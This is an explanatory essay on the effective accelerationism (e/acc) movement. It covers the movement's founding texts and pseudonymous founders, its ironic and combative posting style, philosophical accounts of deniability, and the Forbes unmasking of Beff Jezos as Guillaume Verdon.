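# Memes, Irony and Combative Rhetoric in the Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) Movement

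## What e/acc is and where its style of posting began

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters hold that faster technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence (AI), is good, and that the main threats to it are fear and regulation. They expect competition and free markets to handle the problems of new technology better than governments or expert committees could. The movement has never had much of a programme beyond that. It became known for its supporters' style of posting, which included in-jokes, claims on a cosmic scale, cheerful pictures of the future, and insults for people who wanted to slow AI down.

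E/acc began on tech Twitter, the loose network of founders, engineers, investors and researchers who talk to one another on the platform (renamed X in 2023). According to *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's essay in the Winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis, it grew out of late-night voice conversations there early in the Covid pandemic. Many participants worked at large technology companies, found their employers timid, and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. One of them, who posted as Beff Jezos, later recalled wanting "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". This account comes from the movement's founders, looking back, and Asparouhova is sympathetic to them. If it is roughly right, e/acc started as a way for frustrated engineers to cheer each other up and only later became a position on AI policy.

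### Four accounts and two founding texts

The name dates from 31 May 2022, when the user @creatine_cycle posted jokingly about having just invented a philosophy with three friends: swarthy (@zestular), bayeslord and Beff Jezos, whose name is a pun on the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Swarthy replied, "effective accelerationism". *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, records the exchange. All four posted under lasting pseudonyms that build their own reputations, though *Forbes* identified Jezos in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

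A newsletter setting out the idea appeared the same day. Some accounts credit it to all four, while Know Your Meme credits swarthy alone. That July, Jezos and bayeslord referred readers to "the original post by Swarthy", so one person probably wrote up what the four had discussed. The newsletter is a list of short numbered points interspersed with tweets. In it, swarthy argued that humanity's overarching goal is to preserve consciousness, that technology and markets are gaining power together, and that nobody can stop them. Swarthy also granted that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in this corner of the universe, which fits awkwardly with the movement's later image. From this, swarthy concluded that stalling has risks too, and that people should act now to steer the process.

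Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022. They start from physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up, and that this tendency produces life, evolution and intelligence. They see companies and states as larger organisms, built out of people, that compete for resources. Capitalism, in their view, is itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards the useful organisms. They argue that regulators have only crude models of a system too complicated to predict, so they cannot steer it well, and their attempts destroy the variety it needs to adapt. They conclude that people should let the process run and help it run faster.

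Whether or not the physics is sound, it lets e/acc supporters present a preference for light regulation as obedience to what the two founders called the "will of the universe", and disagreement as arguing with nature. A reader pointed out in the comments under the post that even if a process is natural, it does not follow that anyone should help it along. The reader illustrated this with a parable about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because her decaying body will feed other living things.

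Accelerationism, the second half of the name, is an older body of thought associated with the British philosopher Nick Land, who treated capitalism as a force remaking society. People on Twitter had already sorted themselves into rival camps with tags such as "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional"), so the suffix was a familiar way to declare an allegiance. "Effective" was a joke at the expense of effective altruism.

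### The people it was aimed at

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. *Find the best ways to help others*, its introductory web page, describes it as "using reason and evidence to find the most effective ways to help others". Much of the work is on global health and animal welfare. Some of it is on existential risks, which are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the usual examples, and many effective altruists add advanced AI.

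AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI. Part of it is about misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a weapon. The part that e/acc supporters mock most is the worry about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Alignment, a related term, means getting an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values. AI safety and EA overlap, and parts of EA fund safety research, but many people belong to only one. People on tech Twitter often ignored the difference.

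For a long time, none of this troubled the industry much. Asparouhova describes AI safety as a small research field that technology founders supported the way a rich financier might support the arts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, had turned to these risks in 2005. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of a blog Yudkowsky had started with the economist Robin Hanson.

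The e/acc founders adopted their combative manner in 2022, when the field was still fairly obscure, so it did not begin as a response to the big public warnings about AI that came the following year. On 1 June, a day after the name appeared, Jezos described the movement as a revolt by engineers against "technocrats and authoritarians" who wanted to be gatekeepers of AI, and told readers to help "or get out of the way". The July notes end with a list of replies to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work.)

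The founders sometimes conceded more on substance than their jokes suggested. Bayeslord once complained about tweets claiming that e/acc opposed alignment work, and called that work valuable "reliability engineering". At the same time, bayeslord wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose", an insult that is easier to remember than the concession.

### Two warnings in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the public began to pay attention to what AI could do. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in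 and institute a moratorium". They also called for new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and more than 31,000 eventually did.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter, one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but no leader of Meta did. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed.

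The founders of e/acc had spent a year warning in fairly abstract terms about central control of technology, and the signed request for a government moratorium gave them a concrete and very useful example. Many of the signatories built AI for a living, which let e/acc supporters present the dispute as one about nerve and loyalty inside the industry. When the chief executives of the leading laboratories warned of extinction, suspicious readers could say they wanted rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Asparouhova reports that some onlookers made similar complaints.

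The letter's signatories said they wanted only a step back from the race to ever larger and less predictable models, not "a pause on AI development in general", and they ended by looking forward to a long "AI summer" of benefits. Short posts tend to leave out qualifications like these.

Asparouhova doubts that the quarrel over AI explains e/acc's popularity, since many of the people who took it up did not work on AI. In The New Atlantis, she puts more weight on the public criticism of technology companies since about 2016, which left many in the industry ashamed of it and others tired of being ashamed. The two explanations are compatible, since resentment of that criticism could draw people to e/acc and the warnings of 2023 gave them somebody to argue with.

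### What the platform made possible

Several ordinary features of Twitter shaped how that argument went. First, the site never required real names. A person could post under a pseudonym for years, gain tens of thousands of followers and become prominent on tech Twitter without an employer finding out.

Every account also has a display name, which appears beside each of its posts, and a short biography on its profile page. A tag added to the display name therefore appears with every post, whatever the subject. The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) noted that by September 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, head of the start-up programme Y Combinator, had the "e/acc" tag in their profiles. It is much less clear how many of the people using the tag were committed supporters.

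Users can answer a post by replying to it or quoting it. A reply appears under the original post, where mostly people already following the conversation will see it. A quote-post copies the original into the user's own feed with a comment on top. The user's followers may never have heard of the person quoted and first see that person's words with the mockery attached, so the format suits both jokes and sending a crowd after someone.

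Jezos and bayeslord ended their July 2022 notes by inviting readers to follow them on Twitter, where they often hosted Spaces, live audio rooms that any user can join. People talk at more length in a Space than in a post, and they sometimes disagree. In a March 2023 Space, the musician Grimes, who moves in technology circles, told e/acc's founders "You are freaking people out" and warned that their talk was driving people at non-profits to lobby for regulation.

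Finally, software decides the order in which most users see posts. The main feed on X favours posts that the software predicts will draw engagement, such as likes, replies and reposts, rather than simply listing the latest posts from accounts a user follows. Angry replies count as engagement, so a post that delights one group and enrages another can do very well. Verdon used this to explain his own manner. Santiago Cortés recounts in *E/acc rising* that Verdon described himself to *Forbes* as "just a gentle Canadian" and said the intensity of Beff Jezos was "what gets algorithmically amplified". This explanation is convenient for him and cannot show how much the ranking contributed, but it does suggest that he had noticed what worked and did more of it.

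### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- **31 May 2022:** Swarthy publishes the first e/acc newsletter.
- **10 July 2022:** Jezos and bayeslord publish their statement of principles.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- **July 2023:** Musk renames Twitter X.
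- **October 2023:** Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which, as Fortune (2023) observed, ends with a list of enemies.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days; Lichtenberg (2023) hears an e/acc-flavoured "I told you so" in Andreessen's posts.
- **December 2023:** *Forbes* names Verdon as the person behind Beff Jezos.
- **November 2024:** Donald Trump wins the US presidential election, and some technology investors welcome the result in e/acc's terms.
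- **2025:** Trump takes office; the title of one verdict on the alliance is 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.
- **Autumn 2025:** The Future of Life Institute gathers signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it.
- **March 2026:** A coalition issues the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a call for AI that serves people and does not replace them.
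- **2025 to late 2026:** Government officials take up the word "doomer" in public remarks on AI.

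## Shitposts, grand claims and the defence that it is only a meme

The New Atlantis reports that Beff Jezos has admitted the post in which he introduced e/acc was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately crude, absurd or low-effort post meant to amuse or provoke. The movement's founders made jokes and very large claims, often together, and this has caused difficulty ever since. When critics objected to the claims, supporters could answer, sometimes correctly, that the critics had missed the joke.

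### Joking, half-joking and exaggerating

Some of the humour around e/acc is plain irony, in which a speaker says one thing, means another (often the opposite) and expects the audience to notice. In September 2023 the user @tekbog posted "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks", which Studio Dirt quotes in a piece about the many labels people on tech Twitter were giving themselves. In software, a fork is a copy of a project that is developed separately from the original. The post imitates the music snob who challenges a stranger in a band T-shirt to name ten of the band's songs, and readers who got the reference would have known that @tekbog didn't want a list.

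Post-irony mixes jokes and sincere claims so thoroughly that readers cannot separate them, whereas a competent reader can work out what a speaker meant by plain irony. Even the post-ironic speaker may be unsure which claims are sincere. In *Just saying, just kidding*, a study of how people avoid answering for what they say, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp allows that in some cases speakers "may not be entirely clear on the matter themselves".

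A shitpost can be satire, trolling or exaggeration, because the word describes how crude and silly a post looks and not what its author believes. These are easy to confuse. A satirist has a target and a point, and will usually admit the point if asked. The name Beff Jezos looks like satire of the Amazon founder, but according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from December 2023, Verdon considers Bezos one of the most important people alive, so the name is closer to a fan's pun. A troll wants a reaction and doesn't much care which claim produces it. Someone who exaggerates sincerely means a weaker version of what they say.

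Camp shows that different kinds of indirect speech give speakers different amounts of deniability, the ability to convey a claim and later deny having meant it. A person who insinuates says something harmless to convey something risky, and can later claim to have been "just saying" the harmless part. In one of Camp's examples, bank robbers in Detroit in 1926 asked a cashier whether it wouldn't be a pity if anything happened to his nice little family. A person who jokes can also disown the literal words. People who exaggerate or use a metaphor can deny less, since they plainly claimed something, but they can still argue about what it was.

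A joke can also be sincere. In 1973 President Nixon teased the reporter Helen Thomas about her slacks in front of her colleagues, asked whether they cost less than gowns, heard that they didn't, and said, "Then change." Everyone roared with laughter. Nixon was joking but also meant it, which the comedian Al Franken calls "kidding on the square". Thomas could hardly object without seeming unable to take a joke.

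The e/acc founders joked about effective altruists in much the same way, and they believed what they were saying. In a March 2023 Twitter Space, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the group "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. In the same remarks, he described their targets as part of a "hallmonitor complex" that held civilisation back.

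### The announcement and the principles

Jezos began the short May 2022 announcement like a company launching a product, with "Introducing effective accelerationism". He then called e/acc "a direct product [of the] tech Twitter schizosphere". "Schizosphere" comes from online slang that borrows from "schizophrenia" to describe feverish posts that find patterns everywhere. He closed with a polite, conventional invitation, "We hope you join us in this new endeavour".

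Each of those phrases undercuts the one before it. The author admitted that the idea came from the ridiculous part of Twitter, which forestalled ridicule, but still extended an invitation to readers who liked it. The wording gives some support to each of the first responses that The New Atlantis collected, which varied widely. Several people asked, with an expletive, what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, took the founders at their word, called them "absolutely bonkers" and complained of their "fanaticism + god complex".

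Jezos continued to mock himself in his newsletter's tagline, "Schizoid thoughts about effective accelerationism", which Reletter's directory entry, *Beff's Newsletter*, still shows. The July principles appeared in the same newsletter.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has fewer obvious jokes, but the founders present it in a similar way. They introduce it as "quickly put together point-form notes" and, a line later, as a "fundamental physics-based first-principles explanation" of the movement. The first description would let them excuse weak physics by saying that these were only notes.

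Some of the physics is shaky. The founders say that their central principle derives from "the Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but no theorem has that name. It runs together three related results, the Jarzynski equality, the Crooks fluctuation theorem and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. The most relevant is Crooks's theorem, which concerns a small system driven by an outside force and compares the chance of a process running forwards with the chance of it running in reverse. The ratio between the two grows exponentially with the energy the process wastes as heat. This is presumably why Jezos and bayeslord write that the universe "exponentially favors" some futures over others. Verdon, as a physicist, would know the separate results, so the garbled name may only reflect haste. Most of his readers had no way to check it, however, and mainly took it as a sign that someone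 clever had done the maths.

The founders' use of ordinary words is more important, because it moves the argument from what tends to happen to what people should do. When they first write that the universe "favors" certain futures, they add in brackets that they mean probability. Next they call life's tendency to copy itself "more optimal", using quotation marks and adding "thermodynamically speaking". Towards the end they give the universe a "will", again in quotation marks, and say that e/acc aims to follow it. The commenter with the cancer parable objected to this move from description to prescription.

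The quotation marks in the principles work roughly as "schizosphere" did in the announcement, by showing that the writers know the universe wants nothing. Yet the advice depends on the universe wanting something, or at least on there being a good reason to go along with a physical tendency. The phrasing makes a critic who objects that the universe has no will look painfully literal, but readers who let it pass have accepted the conclusion. Verdon was less careful in speech, telling Fridman that "there's a natural direction where the whole system wants to go", with nothing to mark the verb as figurative.

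Other parts of the vocabulary are in-jokes for engineers. Companies and states are "meta-organisms", and civilisation is a "meta-meta-organism". Government is described in network terms, as a hierarchy that cannot cope with "corruption of root nodes". Then the tone turns religious, and e/acc is about "having faith" in a process that leads to the "technocapital singularity", an idea from Nick Land's circle in which markets and machines improve each other beyond anyone's control. A programmer could enjoy seeing work jargon applied to the fate of the galaxy without believing much of it. But the founders' claim that capitalism is the intelligence of some larger creature can only be true if the meta-meta-organism is more than a figure of speech.

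### "Accelerate or die"

The slogan "accelerate or die" contains the same mixture. Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor, added an exclamation mark and used it as the title of a friendly interview with Verdon. A critic on the site Techdirt treated it as doctrine. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, the critic's essay, which Andrew Pam (2025) reposted, accuses the movement of claiming that humanity faces a binary choice.

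As a joke, the slogan resembles "publish or perish", shouted by someone who may have spent the day on routine programming. It commits that person to nothing, except perhaps a liking for technology, and asking for evidence would be silly.

Read as an exaggeration, it expresses the defensible view that delay does harm too, and that people sometimes die waiting, as when a medicine arrives five years late. Anyone who argues this should give some idea of how much harm is done and which delays cause it. Many people in AI safety would agree with the general point. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI and thinks it could well kill everyone, says that he and nearly everyone who shares his fear strongly support nuclear power and most other technologies.

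Taken literally as a guide to policy, the slogan means there are only two options and slowing down is fatal, so no pause or regulation could be worth having. This needs far more proof, because a defender would have to show both that the slower course kills us and that the faster one doesn't. The slogan leaves out the possibility of accelerating and dying anyway, which is the outcome that worries people in AI safety and which swarthy had acknowledged in the first newsletter.

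Verdon's own statements support the literal reading. As Jezos, he told The New Atlantis that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death", and he told Fridman that he didn't think "stagnation or slowing down is actually an option". In the July principles, he and bayeslord call the wish to keep civilisation in "a static equilibrium" a recipe for "catastrophic failure". This claim about equilibrium is easier to defend than the slogan, partly because almost nobody wants to freeze civilisation, including the signatories of the pause letter.

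Suppose someone posts "accelerate or die" under a news story about a proposed AI law. A critic asks who exactly will die if companies have to test their models first. The poster replies that it was obviously an exaggeration, and that the point is the harm done by over-regulation. The critic asks how large that harm is, and whether it outweighs the risk the law is meant to reduce. The poster then says that it's a meme and that the critic should go outside more. The next day the slogan appears under another story, and the poster has neither defended the strong claim nor given it up.

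Camp gives the example of Donald Trump, who called Barack Obama the founder of the terrorist group ISIS at a rally in August 2016. When an interviewer suggested he meant that Obama had created the vacuum in which the group grew, Trump replied, "No, I meant he's the founder of ISIS." When critics pointed out that this was false, he complained that they didn't get sarcasm. The contradiction is unusually clear here because Trump had rejected a milder reading, and he cannot have meant the remark both literally and sarcastically. On Twitter, the joke and the literal claim usually come from different posts or different people, so the contradiction is harder to see.

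Garry Tan of Y Combinator gave a mild reading of the whole movement. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a post on a blog from the older accelerationist scene, quotes him telling a critic that "Technological optimism is at the core of e/acc". Tan added that he was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc people cared about "creating as much human abundance as possible". Philosophers use the term "motte and bailey" for swapping a bold claim for a safe one under pressure and returning to the bold one later. It would be unfair to accuse Tan of this on this evidence, as he may never have believed anything bolder. But the e/acc label still benefits from having Jezos make the exciting claims while Tan can truthfully answer objections by saying that he only wants abundance.

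Xenogothic found the reply very funny. Many older accelerationists had immediately decided that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism", ordinary business politics expressed in cosmic language. If they are right, critics who feared the grand claims misjudged the movement, because those claims were exaggerations and most people meant Tan's modest version.

### When a denial is credible

One could say that the speaker decides what a post meant, because nobody else can see what the speaker intended. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker comes close to this view, arguing that people can be held to what they state outright but never to what they insinuate, since they can "always wriggle out of it".

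Camp disagrees, arguing that a denial is credible only if the speaker could reasonably have meant something else. The alternative has to fit the literal words and the conversation so far, rest on background assumptions that a listener could actually have made, and leave the remark with some point. So a denial fails when there is only one reasonable reading, or when all the reasonable readings have the same objectionable consequence. The standard is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable listener to take the words, so what the speaker later says about private intentions does not settle it.

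This test is hard to apply on Twitter. Clues such as tone, timing and who is in the room reveal an indirect message, but Camp notes that they are difficult to carry out of the original conversation. A quote-post removes most of them, so strangers may see a threat where the author's friends saw a running gag. The lost context can also make a denial easier to believe. Camp borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman the idea that people who deny their meaning play to a "virtual audience", pretending that they spoke in a more innocent setting. On Twitter the audience is real and includes thousands of people who missed the original exchange and have no particular reason to doubt the denial.

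A denial can also work without convincing anyone. The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou distinguish deniability from what they call untouchability. On their account, a speaker has deniability if it would be irrational for listeners to draw certain conclusions, and is untouchable if listeners would be foolish to act on their conclusions, however well founded. Helen Thomas and everyone else knew what Nixon meant, but protesting would have harmed her more than him. A researcher who writes an eleven-paragraph reply to a joke about thermodynamics is in the same position.

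Peet (2024) offers a rival explanation in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*. Listeners can have very good reason to be confident about what a speaker meant and still not know it, just as someone with a lottery ticket can be nearly certain of losing without knowing it before the draw. That would explain why a critic who is almost sure that a post was serious still hesitates to accuse its author. According to MIT SHASS's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Sam Berstler of MIT thinks instead that denials depend on "non-acknowledgement norms", the social habit of keeping quiet about things that everyone knows.

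These philosophers disagree about why an unconvincing denial succeeds, and their examples come mostly from offices, police stops and politics. But on all their accounts, a denial can succeed even when listeners are fairly sure it is false. So if an e/acc supporter gets away with saying "it was a joke", that is weak evidence that they were joking.

### Solana's defence and Mowshowitz's reply

The best-known version of the "only a meme" defence appeared on 2 December 2023, the day after *Forbes* revealed who Beff Jezos was. Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires (2023), was furious with the magazine. He described Jezos as the unofficial leader of a "plucky, pro-technology meme community", with an early-stage company, 50,000 followers and very little power. He called effective accelerationism a "joke name". He wrote that e/acc was not a cult and, in his opinion, "not even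 a movement", but "just a funny, technologically progressive meme".

Solana was mainly arguing that *Forbes* had no business unmasking a harmless man. Other people have used the same thought to wave away criticism of e/acc's ideas, and for that purpose it needs to run like this:

1. E/acc is a joke.
2. Jokes assert nothing.
3. So critics who read e/acc literally are mistaken.

Mowshowitz answered within days. He condemned the unmasking as strongly as Solana did, but he called the meme defence "gaslighting". He wrote that memes do not declare everyone who disagrees with them an enemy, accuse opponents of belonging to a cult, ask people which side they are on, put badges of loyalty in their profiles or write several manifestos. He conceded that in a saner world e/acc would have stayed a meme.

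Mowshowitz's list is effective but uneven. A profile badge or a cult accusation can be a joke, but manifestos are harder to explain away because people write them to state what they believe. When his post appeared on LessWrong, a commenter replied that groups of people who share a meme do all of these things constantly, and that an idea could turn those who absorb it into rude fanatics without ever producing a movement.

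The commenter uses "meme" in its older sense, for any idea that spreads as people copy it. A meme in that sense can be serious, as many religious and political ideas are. Jezos seems to have meant something similar when he called e/acc a "mimetic optimism virus". The defence only works if "meme" means a funny picture or catchphrase that nobody is supposed to believe. Solana's phrase covers both senses, which makes it sound more convincing than it is. E/acc is a meme in the older sense, but it does not follow that e/acc is a joke.

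The founders' own account counts against the claim that e/acc is only a joke. In the podcast interview, recorded the same month, Verdon said that he had written "the manifesto" with bayeslord and had felt a responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". He also said that many executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of their decisions. Fridman granted that the movement leaned towards "the memes and the lols" but believed that it had an intellectual foundation. Lonsdale calls e/acc both a set of viral memes and "a cohesive framework". All three are sympathetic to e/acc, and none of them defends it by saying that it has no content.

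Some readers took e/acc seriously from the start. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* looks for reasons not to adopt the label, finds none, and singles out the July principles as the most interesting of the founding texts. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto named @BasedBeffJezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, and 404 Media argues that Andreessen was only formalising a position that executives and "Twitter shitposters" already held. Verdon may have begun with a joke, but by late 2023 a fair number of people with money and influence had come to take it seriously.

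The claim that jokes assert nothing is also too strong. It holds for @tekbog's ten forks, but not for Nixon or anyone else who jokes and means it. Even a joke that asserts nothing takes things for granted. A joke that casts AI safety researchers as hall monitors only works on people who already suspect that the researchers enjoy telling others off.

The defence is only partly right. Critics sometimes wrongly treat a throwaway post as a policy paper. Solana was also right that e/acc had no members or agreed doctrine, so we can infer little about one supporter's views from another's post. But the defence does not apply to texts that their authors presented as explanations of what they think.

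### Whether intelligence has to stay human

A few lines in the principles are very hard to treat as a joke and have caused more argument than the rest. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as a brain or a computer chip. They contrast this with transhumanism, the project of using technology to improve and extend human beings. They find it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path, and compare doing so to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" are post-humanists, they write. They say "the light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to be "transduced to non-biological substrates" to spread to the stars, and that people should work on speeding this up.

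Mowshowitz thought that Jezos supported actions Jezos himself expected would probably kill everyone, and that Jezos was fine with that. He was confident Jezos would accept this description but, citing an informal survey, said it did not apply to most people with the e/acc label. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly doubted that he and Jezos had much to debate, since they seemed to agree on which actions would lead to which outcomes and to disagree only on whether the outcome was terrible.

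Several LessWrong commenters thought this was unfair. One accused Mowshowitz of "a great deal of incuriosity" about Jezos's beliefs and of relying on Yudkowsky's impression of them. The commenter quoted the principles' lines about consciousness and said the charge of not caring about consciousness was false. Another passed on a friend's more detailed defence. The friend said Jezos did not expect AI to kill people, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less by his own standard and because markets would not reward anything so destructive. The friend called e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy, meaning that it expects AI to turn out well without special effort, but said e/acc supporters would be glad if some conscious machines survived an asteroid that wiped out humanity.

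A third commenter said that Jezos deliberately hid his point under "layers of irony and nonsense technobabble", so that the passage had many possible readings. Someone else was unsure how deliberate it was. Mowshowitz wanted to settle the matter in a live debate, and complained that Jezos had backed out of one with safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and refused another with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Jezos did agree to debate Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company.

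The wording is loose. "Transduced" could mean that people copy their minds onto computers, in which case humans would be part of the transition. Jezos and bayeslord also write of "evolutionary forks", and a fork can leave the parent species alive. The wording could also mean that machines replace us. The founders sometimes used their own terms inconsistently. Their principles contrast post-humanism with transhumanism, but in the transcript of the Twitter Space eight months later, Jezos describes himself as having had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent".

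These lines contain no prediction that AI will kill everybody and no approval of that outcome. Mowshowitz's summary follows from the principles only if one also assumes that building advanced AI quickly would probably be fatal, as he and Yudkowsky believe. Mowshowitz says that Jezos had accepted this elsewhere, but the principles do not show it. The founders had also spoken in favour of alignment work. By Camp's test, a denial that the text calls for human extinction is therefore credible.

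The same test counts against the founders on a narrower point, because they nowhere make the survival of biological humans a condition of success. This holds whether people upload themselves, live alongside their machine descendants or disappear. The founders want to preserve and spread intelligence and consciousness, and they tell readers not to worry about "zombie" minds, intelligent machines with no inner experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. One LessWrong commenter reasonably asked for evidence. Another noted that the first very capable AI systems might well not be conscious, which would give anyone who cared about consciousness a reason to slow down.

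Verdon held to this view after he lost his pseudonym. He told Fridman that artificial minds would eventually make good points about how to run civilisation and that people should listen, asking, "why should we restrict free speech to biological intelligences only?" The interview was long and friendly, and he did not present the idea as a joke. Tan can fairly reply that he promised only human abundance and that people who add a tag to their profile do not have to agree with its inventors. Jezos and bayeslord cannot make that reply, because they wrote that "e/acc" itself, not merely some of its supporters, had no particular allegiance to biological life.

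## Posting under a pseudonym

Guillaume Verdon co-wrote those lines about biological life under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and for nearly a year and a half few of his readers knew who he was. Anonymity might explain much of e/acc's manner, since people who can't be traced have less to lose by being rude or extravagant. Verdon's posts allow a rough test of this, because he was publicly identified in December 2023 and kept posting.

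### What kind of account it was

A pseudonym lasts, so readers can hold earlier statements against its owner without knowing who the owner is. A strictly anonymous text, such as an unsigned leaflet, gives readers no identity to follow. People often use "anonymous" for both, and Verdon describes his own account that way. "Pseudonymous" is more accurate, because the Beff Jezos account had followers, a history and a reputation worth protecting.

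A sock puppet is an extra account whose owner pretends to be an independent person, usually to fake support, as when a novelist reviews his own book under other names. Verdon would have been doing something similar if he had used Jezos to praise Guillaume Verdon, or had secretly run several of the four founding accounts. On his podcast, Lex Fridman asked Verdon whether he was also bayeslord, and Verdon said no. Verdon also said that he had kept his legal name publicly separate from both his company and the account, which would be unusual if he were using the account as a sock puppet.

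It is harder to say whether Jezos was a performed character, whose opinions and manners need not be Verdon's own. Verdon told Fridman that in the early days he thought "Beff is just the character", and that he pushed his own thoughts a bit further. Then people who had met him started telling him that he was Beff, and he came to agree before any journalist had connected the two.

He gave a similar explanation in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 episode of the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, recorded for a documentary. He called Jezos an "instrumental character" and said he had not wanted the account to match his actual demeanour, but he denied that it was "kayfabe or LARP". Kayfabe is the pretence among professional wrestlers that their staged fights are real, and a LARP is a live-action role-playing game.

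By his own account, Verdon held the opinions he posted under the pseudonym Jezos but put on the swagger. He therefore has less room to disown those opinions than an actor has to disown a villain's, because he can say only that he exaggerated.

Verdon was working at Google when he picked the name "Beff Jezos," and he told Manifold that he chose it partly so that anyone trying to guess his employer would think of Amazon.

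### Verdon's reasons for hiding

Verdon opened the account while working at X, Google's experimental laboratory (not the renamed Twitter). Staff there could not discuss their projects even with other Google employees. He told Fridman that he had started posting under another name to relieve the pressure of answering for everything he said. He had not realised how much guarding his speech had also narrowed his thinking. He recommended second accounts to young people for the same reason, and compared using one to a debating exercise in which a student argues for an assigned position to see where it leads.

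Anyone who has worked somewhere cautious will probably recognise the need to think freely. But Verdon's example was an account with about 20 followers, where a bad idea has no consequences. That need is a better reason to try out half-formed thoughts on a small account than to lead a movement under a pseudonym.

Verdon also wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or his record. He enjoyed building a following from nothing, which he compared to restarting a video game with the skills he had learned the first time. As he pointed out to Manifold, his position at Google would probably have made people take him more seriously, so he was giving up an advantage. But readers sometimes have good reason to ask who is writing. For example, someone who reads that markets will make AI reliable without heavy regulation may want to know whether the writer has an AI company.

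His other reason was protection. He told Fridman that he and his allies were "speaking truth to power" by pointing out that some proposed AI rules would suit the largest companies, and that fear of AI helped those companies get such rules. He said pseudonyms stop powerful people from finding out whom to pressure. This old and respectable argument applied well to a Google employee criticising the industry. It applied less well after he left to start a company, although he still had investors to worry about.

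The persona also made Verdon harder to argue with. When Fridman asked about humour, he said "It's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog", or with a cartoon of an intergalactic Jeff Bezos, and still take yourself seriously. He said the jokes and cartoons had camouflaged the movement from people who care about status, which let it grow quickly. A respectable opponent who argued with Jezos risked looking silly, while the pseudonym protected Verdon's own dignity. If he had posted jokes under his own name and photograph, he would have shared more of that risk.

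### How Forbes found him

Reporters at *Forbes* identified Verdon mainly by his voice, comparing recordings of talks he had given under his own name with recordings of Jezos speaking in Twitter Spaces. According to Verdon, they also went through company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and looked at his private Facebook account.

He remembers it happening fast. On a Thursday, a reporter had only some of the information. Then colleagues at the magazine pooled their notes and, as he put it, "had way too much". They contacted investors in his start-up, Extropic, who messaged him to warn that the story was coming and ask what he was going to do. This frightened him, because investors are the closest thing a founder has to a boss. The reporters told him that his identity was a matter of public interest. He thought this was because he had just reached 50,000 followers.

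Mike Solana, writing in Pirate Wires, gives more of the magazine's side, though he is hostile to it. He had obtained emails from the reporter, Emily Baker-White, and wrote that she and her editors had discussed the public interest before going ahead. He took this to mean that the whole technology desk had a policy of naming pseudonymous people. Verdon gave Baker-White an interview, and Solana says he did so "under extreme emotional duress".

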